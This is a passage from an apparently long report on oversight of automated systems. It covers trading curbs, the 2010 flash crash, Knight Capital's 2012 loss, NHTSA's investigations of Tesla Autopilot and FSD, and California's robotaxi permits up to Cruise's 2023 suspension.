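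The exchange imposed the curbs nine times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, an average of more than once per trading day. It attributed the increase to volatility, but the index had also risen so much that the fixed 50-point trigger was a far smaller percentage move. In early 1999, a 2% move was equivalent to 180 points (Cboe, 1999), so 50 points was only about 0.6%. The NYSE switched to a 2% trigger that year, and imposed the curbs only once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

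The exchange abolished its curbs on index arbitrage in October 2007. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), it argued that the curbs neither restrained volatility nor increased it, and that they singled out one strategy among many. The second argument was strong, but the exchange offered no measurements to support the first. It also had a commercial reason to drop a restriction on orders sent to its own systems while it was losing business. The SEC had doubted since 1999 that restricting index arbitrage made sense, and it let the change take effect immediately.

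### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Less than three years later, on May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about 15. The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, released a joint explanation that September, available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

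At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, in which people had also weighed price and time, had taken more than five hours.

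High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for long, bought many of the contracts at first, then resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so it raised the rate at which the fund company's program sold. If traders passed 10,000 contracts back and forth in a minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next, even if nobody wanted to keep them.

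By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050, worth about $57 million. That was less than 1% of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling, however, partly because investors had left standing orders to sell if prices dropped. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in about four minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Aviation and railways can't cancel their accidents, but the remedy was crude, because an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got no relief.

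### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributed the crash to a nervous market combined with one very large, badly designed sale. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings support the joint report but do not independently confirm it, because the report's staff had relied partly on an early version of the same analysis.

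Others emphasize the links between markets more. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and arbitrageurs normally keep their prices in line. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a study also called *The Flash Crash*, present what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down, leaving the fund company to rely on buyers in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

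In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with the full record of orders, including those that never led to a trade. Sarao's orders sat far from the current price, and the researchers found that imbalances between buy and sell orders at that distance had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao probably did not cause the crash and could not have foreseen it. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud and received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His plea did not settle what caused the crash.

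The first two explanations are compatible, since the sale could have started a fall that failed arbitrage made worse. The evidence that Sarao was a main cause is much weaker. But Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the day, and that researchers cannot see the code of the programs that were trading. Market regulators had no equivalent of the simulator in which investigators could reproduce the 737 MAX failure. This made it hard to identify a particular program to restrict, so regulators relied on limits that applied to everyone.

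### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

The SEC had proposed one such limit in January 2010, before the flash crash. Only brokers and other members can trade directly on an exchange, but some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's identity. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) distinguishes direct market access, in which orders pass through the broker's systems, from sponsored access, in which they bypass those systems. In the "naked" form of sponsored access, nobody checks the orders before they reach the market. Langton (2010), in *SEC bans ‘unfiltered’ access to markets*, reports that the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared this to lending a car to a friend without a licence.

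The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. According to *Rule 15c3-5*, the SEC's guide for small firms, brokers' systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. Brokers generally have to control these checks themselves instead of leaving them to the customer. They must also review the checks every year, and the chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule.

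The rule restricts a program's authority but not its autonomy. A program may still trade without anyone watching, but only up to a certain size. This suits a market in which thousands of firms constantly change their software, because the limit should hold whatever the program does, provided the broker puts it in the right place.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

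Knight used an automated router to split each customer order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

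In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new NYSE scheme for small investors. The firm's programmers reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to replace the old code on all eight of the router's servers and installed the new version in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Staged installation, usually a good precaution, could do little here because orders for the new scheme would not arrive until 1 August.

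That morning, from about 8:01, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded.

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight's engineers tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too and turned a fault on one missed server into a common-cause failure across all eight. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake, and had also mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares.

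The SEC identified several missing safeguards, any of which might have prevented the loss or reduced it.

| Safeguard | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A second check of newly installed software | No written procedure for the router |
| A retest of old code after changes | None after the 2005 change |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | No adequate check |
| An automatic stop at a firm-wide capital limit | None |
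| Alerts about the firm's total exposure | A screen that someone had to watch, which did not show the limits and ran late when trading was heavy |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | None |

The capital limit mattered most because it would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed that limit in less than a second, too quickly for someone watching the screen to stop them. Someone with clear instructions to disconnect the router could still have prevented most of the loss.

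Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. In the review, it mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

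The penalty was $12 million, under 3% of what Knight had already lost. SEC (2013) describes the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with a rival the following year.

### Pauses, halts and kill functions

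Other limits stop trading for everyone. Within weeks of the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in any stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes, a trigger described in Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. These pauses began only after the extreme trades had happened, so in 2013 exchanges began replacing them with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

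Large falls in the S&P 500 also halt trading across the whole market. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* gives the current triggers as 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends it for the day.

In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues to test their technology, maintain backups and report serious failures. It does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router.

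European rules regulate the programs more directly. Since January 2018, firms in the European Union have had to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially changing it. When they first release it, they must set limits in advance, for example on the number of orders it can place and the markets it can trade on. They must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. These steps resemble a trust ladder, except that the firm judges its own results and no regulator has to approve the algorithm.

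Stopping a trading program is much safer than switching off an aircraft's controls in flight, but it can still be expensive. A kill function cancels orders that have not yet led to trades. It would have stopped Knight's losses from growing, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

### Do the pauses work?

The evidence on trading pauses is mixed, mainly because nobody can observe what prices would have done without one. The five-second stop in the E-mini is the most favourable case, since the recovery began almost immediately afterwards. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a major S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began, so traders were seeing stale prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labelled as late. Traders may have returned because they could now tell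 which prices to ignore. The researchers called this explanation tentative and thought the pause might still have been necessary.

The prospect of a halt can also make a fall worse, because traders rush to sell before trading stops. Carlson reports that this happened on the afternoon of the 1987 crash, after the SEC's chairman mentioned a possible temporary closure. China had a similar problem in January 2016, when it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Because the two triggers were so close, traders hurried to sell as soon as the first halt ended. Both halts occurred on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system.

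The American triggers, which are set further apart, caused no such spiral in March 2020, when the 7% trigger halted trading on four days. The S&P 500 finished three of those days lower than it had been at the halt, with falls of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%, but it never reached the 13% trigger. The halts did not reverse the falls, though they may have given investors time to find information and arrange funding.

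Trading pauses in single stocks can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Arbitrageurs keep the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it holds, which is difficult when trading in either keeps stopping. The NYSE's curbs had created a similar problem in 1987 by hindering arbitrage between futures and shares.

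### Rules for trading programs that use AI

Most regulators apply the same rules to AI as to other trading software. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not trading. In June 2025, the US SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software to influence investors, along with a plan to extend its systems rule to large brokers.

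Limits on order size and total exposure suit AI well, because they do not require understanding how a program chooses its trades. Testing is harder than it is for a conventional algorithm, because a model that keeps learning can change its behaviour without a programmer editing it, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

India has gone further for algorithms offered to small investors. Under rules that its securities regulator, SEBI, issued in February 2025 and applied in full from April 2026, exchanges must register these algorithms and label their orders, so that they can shut off one algorithm without stopping the rest. If users cannot see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a report explaining the strategy, and register the algorithm again whenever the logic changes. These requirements must be met before an algorithm is used, but they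 set no maximum failure rate.

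## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: expansion by software update

Tesla can give its cars more autonomy without asking a federal regulator first. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but not how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a feature once it is on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Tesla has therefore decided on almost every expansion itself, and has often delivered them by sending new software to cars that people already owned. Most restrictions on these features followed crashes, misuse or pressure from NHTSA.

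Tesla has offered two driving systems. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems in customers' cars, which means the driver must supervise them. The company's robotaxis use related software with nobody at the wheel.

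### Eleven years of grants and restrictions

| Date | Change | Who decided | Stated reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autosteer released | Tesla | Its own testing |
| January 2016 | Autosteer's speed capped on residential and undivided roads | Tesla | Misuse by drivers |
| September 2016 | Drivers who keep ignoring warnings lose Autosteer until they park | Tesla, during an NHTSA investigation | Inattentive drivers |
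| October 2020 to November 2022 | FSD extended from a small test group to every North American buyer who asks for it | Tesla | Drivers' safety scores, until Tesla dropped that condition |
| February 2023 | Recall of 362,758 cars with FSD | Tesla, at NHTSA's request | Unsafe behaviour at junctions and speeding |
| December 2023 | Recall of 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot | Tesla, after talks with NHTSA | Driver checks too weak to prevent misuse |
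| June 2025 | Robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, with an employee on board | Tesla | Its own testing |
| January 2026 | First rides in Austin without the employee | Tesla | Its own judgement that the cars were ready |
| September 2026 | Rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals | Tesla | Its own certification that the car meets federal standards |

Tesla designed Autosteer for highways and other limited-access roads, according to TechRadar's *Tesla crash rate fell 40% after Autopilot's Autosteer feature was installed*, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Some filmed themselves with their hands off the wheel. The January 2016 update limited the car to 5 miles an hour over the speed limit on residential roads and roads without a central divider, but drivers could still use Autosteer there.

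On 7 May 2016 a Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA found that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not activate, and that the driver did not brake or steer. The NTSB later reported that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. It recommended that carmakers prevent such systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for.

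Tesla chose to penalise inattentive drivers instead. Under its new rule, a driver who ignored repeated alerts could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive, according to Automotive Fleet. The lockout penalised only people who were misusing the system, but a driver could avoid it by touching the wheel now and then without watching the road.

As Tesla widened access to FSD from 2021, its cars scored owners on hard braking, fast cornering, following distance and similar habits, and those with high scores got the software first. Careful drivers may well be better supervisors, but the score didn't measure how often FSD made mistakes. Then, in November 2022, Tesla gave the software to any buyer in North America who requested it.

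Three months later Tesla recalled those cars because FSD might go straight from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign or exceed the speed limit. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software fix. In early 2024 it replaced most of FSD's hand-written driving code with neural networks trained on video. As a result, much of the earlier service record no longer applied to the system in use.

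### The 40% claim

NHTSA closed its investigation of the Florida crash in January 2017 without asking for a recall. The agency reported that Teslas' crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. Electrek gives the underlying figures as 1.3 crashes per million miles before and 0.8 after. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the finding the same day, according to Fortune (2017). Tesla cited it again in 2018, after another driver died while using Autopilot.

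NHTSA used mileage and airbag data that Tesla supplied for its 2014 to 2016 cars. It counted all miles driven after Autosteer was installed, whether or not Autosteer was on. It therefore compared cars that had Autosteer with cars that did not yet have it.

NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote to its report, quoted in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, that only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before they received Autopilot. The other two thirds contributed only to the "after" figure. If their owners drove more carefully or on safer roads than the others, the crash rate would have fallen even if Autosteer had no effect. Tesla had also introduced automatic emergency braking earlier in 2015, so some of the "before" miles came from cars without it.

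Quality Control Systems, the statistics firm behind that reanalysis, sued for the data and published its results in 2019. It found complete mileage records for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For many of the rest, the distance driven around the time of installation was unknown, and NHTSA had left those miles out.

Missing miles can easily produce a fall of this size. If there were 13 crashes over 16 million miles before installation, the true rate would be about 0.8 per million. If the records covered only 10 million of those miles, the calculated rate would be 1.3, and a feature with no effect would appear to have cut the crash rate by almost 40%.

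Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. These cars were an unrepresentative 13% of the total, so the increase is poor evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. Tesla also objected that the firm had discarded most of the data. But the analysis shows that the result depended on how analysts handled missing data. NHTSA had already backed away from the claim in 2018, when it described its work as a cursory comparison that had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness.

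The 2017 report was more cautious than the response to it. According to Automotive Fleet, NHTSA said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Releases Final Findings on Fatal Tesla Collision* nevertheless listed the 40% fall among the most important findings.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a second Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas hit or endangered stationary emergency vehicles. By April 2024 it had reviewed 956 crashes that initial reports linked to Autopilot. Investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). They sorted the other 467 into three groups.

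| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car drifted off the road | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. The 489 crashes that NHTSA set aside included 16 more fatal ones, four of which it could not classify and one of which involved FSD, so 13 is best read as a minimum.

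The strongest evidence is the timing of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In a related set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

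These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. The checks relied heavily on detecting force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. Autopilot was easy to switch on, worked on many kinds of road and had considerable control over steering and speed. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing weak driver monitoring with permissive operation.

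Autopilot combined weak driver monitoring with the ability to go for long stretches without the driver's help, and the combination mattered more than either part. Weak monitoring might be adequate for a system that needs help every few seconds, because the driver has to stay involved. With Autopilot, each long stretch without help gave people good reason to expect that the next would be fine too. Autopilot also resisted a driver's attempts to steer, and Autosteer switched off if the driver pushed harder. Other makers' systems paused and then resumed, so drivers could make small corrections without losing the assistance. NHTSA thought the name made matters worse, since "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of the system had been deceptive.

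However, the investigation didn't establish how often Autopilot crashes per mile, or whether people driving by hand crash more. It looked at crashes, so it missed the cases where a driver looked up in time to avoid one. Tesla also didn't know about every crash, because it mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. NHTSA argued that the driver checks had failed in a recognisable and avoidable way, and the timings support this well.

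### The recall and the crashes that followed

Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023, two years and four months after the investigation began. It wrote in its recall report that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the case. Tesla maintained that the driver is responsible for the car whenever a Level 2 system is on, and that its manuals and alerts made this clear. It conceded only that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse in certain circumstances.

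The remedy was a free software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists its five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change | NHTSA's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not notice that Autosteer had switched off | An optional setting that also turns off cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably | Off by default on existing cars, and drivers could change it while moving |
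| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Crashes of the same types continued |
| Attention lapsed just after switching on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive it was |
| Drivers stopped supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs | Crashes of the same types continued |
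| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen of some models | With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when warnings began |

Tesla could have blocked Autosteer on unsuitable roads, as the NTSB had recommended in 2017, but the remedy still let drivers decide where to use it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). Missy Cummings of George Mason University doubted that any monitoring would be enough, because a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

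NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry on the day it closed the investigation. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the new software: nine frontal, six from lost grip and five after accidental steering overrides. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. At that rate, there would have been about 80 in the four and a half months after the recall. But the count of 20 was preliminary and excluded cars that had not yet received the update. Without the miles driven, it could not show whether the remedy worked.

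NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly figures for those miles, with and without the remedy, but does not appear to have published a conclusion since. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had the update by January 2026. Few recalls that require a visit to a garage come close to that. Reaching nearly every car is an advantage of Tesla's approach, but the completion rate does not measure how well the fix works.

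### Ten times safer than a human driver?

Tesla's executives have made much larger safety claims for FSD. Its finance chief and the chair of its board have both said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Musk has shown investors a chart with "85% less crashes". Reuters published an investigation of these figures in May 2026, and two senators then set out the main objections in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

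The most serious problem is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, then compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off an airbag. Electrek reports that Reuters found this mismatch had inflated the claimed advantage about threefold. Correcting it would reduce "ten times safer" to roughly three times safer, which would still be impressive if it held up against the other objections.

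The age of the vehicles also favours Tesla. The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic braking, so a new car from any maker should do better than average. Teenagers also crash far more often than middle-aged people and are less likely to be driving an expensive new car.

Software can appear safer than human drivers simply because it is used on safer roads. Suppose that both have one crash per million miles on highways and three on city streets. If the software does 90% of its miles on highways and people do only 30% of theirs there, the software will average 1.2 crashes per million miles and people will average 2.4. The software's crash rate will be half as high, even though it is no safer on either type of road. This was a particular weakness of Tesla's older Autopilot figures, since drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways. Tesla's newer FSD figures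 report highway and other driving separately, which is a clear improvement.

The senators also criticised Tesla for attributing a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The shorter window probably has a modest effect. In NHTSA's detailed study of 55 crashes after accidental steering overrides, 43 happened within five seconds of the override, so a five-second rule would have counted most of them. Missing data could matter more, because a violent crash can destroy the antenna needed to report it.

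Tesla has a reasonable case on several of these points. It publishes mileage and crash figures that most carmakers don't, and its cars report many crashes automatically, while other companies often wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA thought this difference in reporting did not fully explain the gap between Tesla's crash reports and those of other makers, so its Autopilot investigation looked at how the crashes had happened as well as how many there were. Tesla also compares FSD with manually driven Teslas, which largely controls for the age of the vehicle but not for the driver's choice of when to use FSD, since people may take over for a difficult junction or in heavy rain.

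Seven former Tesla workers who labelled driving videos told Reuters that they would not trust FSD to drive them (investigation reprinted by Carrier Management, 2026). Their accounts help identify kinds of failure, including near misses with children, but are a poor guide to how common failures are, because the workers' job included reviewing cases in which something had gone wrong.

Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD together with a person who corrects it. If drivers prevented 99 of every 100 crashes the software would have caused, the published crash rate would be a hundredth of the rate for the software alone. Data from supervised miles can support a claim that FSD helps an attentive driver. To justify removing the driver, Tesla would also need to show how often people intervened and what would have happened if they had not.

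### Robotaxis without a monitor

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, using a small number of Model Y cars to carry invited passengers within a limited area. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Texas, unlike California, did not then require a permit for driverless cars, but a law passed that month would later require companies to obtain state authorisation.

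In January 2026 Tesla started giving some rides without an employee in the car to monitor it. It began with a few cars and kept monitors in the others, which was a sensible way to limit the harm from a mistake. But Tesla hadn't announced beforehand a failure rate that the service had to meet. It has also published little about how often the monitors intervened, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitored rides justified the change.

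The Cybercab followed on 3 September 2026. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) reports that Tesla sent dozens of them onto Austin's streets, and that its existing robotaxi service had by then spread to five other cities in Texas and Florida. The Cybercab has no controls for a passenger to take over, whereas a passenger in a Model Y could in principle climb into the driver's seat.

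NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The agency is examining the data behind Tesla's certification, including the company's view that some federal standards do not apply to the car, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reports that a similar review of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began in 2022 and ended in 2025 with a temporary exemption. The audit could force Tesla to change the Cybercab or seek an exemption, but it is mainly about equipment, so passing it would not show that the car drives well.

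### The open investigations

Two other NHTSA investigations deal more directly with how the software drives, one of which concerns poor visibility. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all.

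The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024, and began work on a fix the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the fix might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more advanced stage and began looking at six more incidents. Its estimate of the number of cars involved had risen from 2.4 million when the case opened in October 2024 to 3.2 million by then, as Tesla kept adding cars with FSD.

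The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Cars ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes and drove straight on from turn-only lanes. Tesla's February 2023 recall was supposed to address the last of these. Several incidents occurred at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A problem at one junction can be fixed quickly, but the software may still make the same mistake at others.

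NHTSA is also asking whether drivers had time to intervene. This goes further than the Autopilot investigation, in which most hazards had been visible for several seconds. If a car that has stopped at a red light suddenly pulls out, even an attentive driver may react too late, and better driver monitoring would not help.

Both investigations were still under way in September 2026, along with a third into Tesla's late reporting of crashes. In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition is based on three video links and involves no crashes.

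NHTSA has also closed an inquiry into Tesla's remote parking feature, which lets an owner summon the car with a phone, after about 100 reported crashes and subsequent software updates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Nobody had been hurt, because the cars were moving slowly over short distances. The feature had considerable autonomy but little authority, so its mistakes did little harm.

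The Cybercab has far more of both. It had been in eight crashes within about two months of its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Eight crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but unremarkable over several million, and some may have been other drivers' fault. NHTSA's crash-reporting rule does not require companies to submit mileage. In June, the two senators asked the agency to start collecting it, along with the number of vehicles, the type of road and the data behind any public claim about safety.

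## Robotaxis in California: Cruise lost its permits, Waymo kept expanding

Tesla could start its robotaxi service in Austin without a state permit because Texas did not yet require one. California requires several permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether companies may charge for rides in them. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its driverless permits in October 2023 and never got them back. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expanded from San Francisco to much of the state, until the DMV barred it from freeways in November 2026.

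### The permit steps

The California DMV has allowed testing with a driver since 2014, and driverless testing and public deployment since 2018. It tightened the rules in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the current requirements for deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving one of Waymo's expansions, explains the separate permission to charge fares.

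| Step | Agency | What the company must provide for an ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | $5 million of insurance or similar cover, and trained test drivers with good records |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a link to remote staff, and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| Public deployment | DMV | 50,000 test miles without a driver, a safety case, and data on crashes, hard braking and stranded cars |
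| Charging for driverless rides | CPUC | The DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

Cruise and Waymo won their first permits under the weaker 2018 rules, which set no minimum mileage. Each company had to certify that it had tested its vehicle and was satisfied that the vehicle was safe (PropertyCasualty360, 2018). The DMV could refuse a permit if it saw an unreasonable risk, but it relied heavily on what the company told it.

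A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The 2026 rules require it to cover equipment faults, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company still writes the case and chooses the operating conditions, and the deployment requirements set no maximum crash rate.

The mileage requirement can reveal only gross faults. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have nearly a 40% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. Extending a permit to new areas requires only 25,000 test miles.

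The CPUC reviews how a company will help passengers find the right car, answer their calls and respond to hostile people. It does not assess the driving. Cities cannot veto its permits. In 2026 San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymos could block its trolley tracks, but CPUC staff rejected the objection as outside their review because the DMV is responsible for road safety.

### Cruise: eleven weeks from approval to suspension

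On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite opposition from city officials. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the county's transportation authority had complained in January about driverless cars blocking traffic for periods ranging from minutes to hours. The city had also asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before allowing any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

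Within days of the approval, Cruise cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine that had its siren and lights on. InsideEVs reports that the DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The cut was voluntary because the DMV's only formal powers at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later said its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour.

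The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, effective immediately and with no end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver (GM Authority, 2023), so the suspension in effect returned the company to the first stage of the permit process.

### Unsafe driving or incomplete disclosure?

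According to F&I and Showroom, the DMV gave two main grounds: the cars were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second concerned a meeting on 3 October, the day after the crash. In its suspension order, the DMV found that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's attempt to pull over, which made it harder to evaluate the cars properly and in time. The DMV learned of the manoeuvre from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

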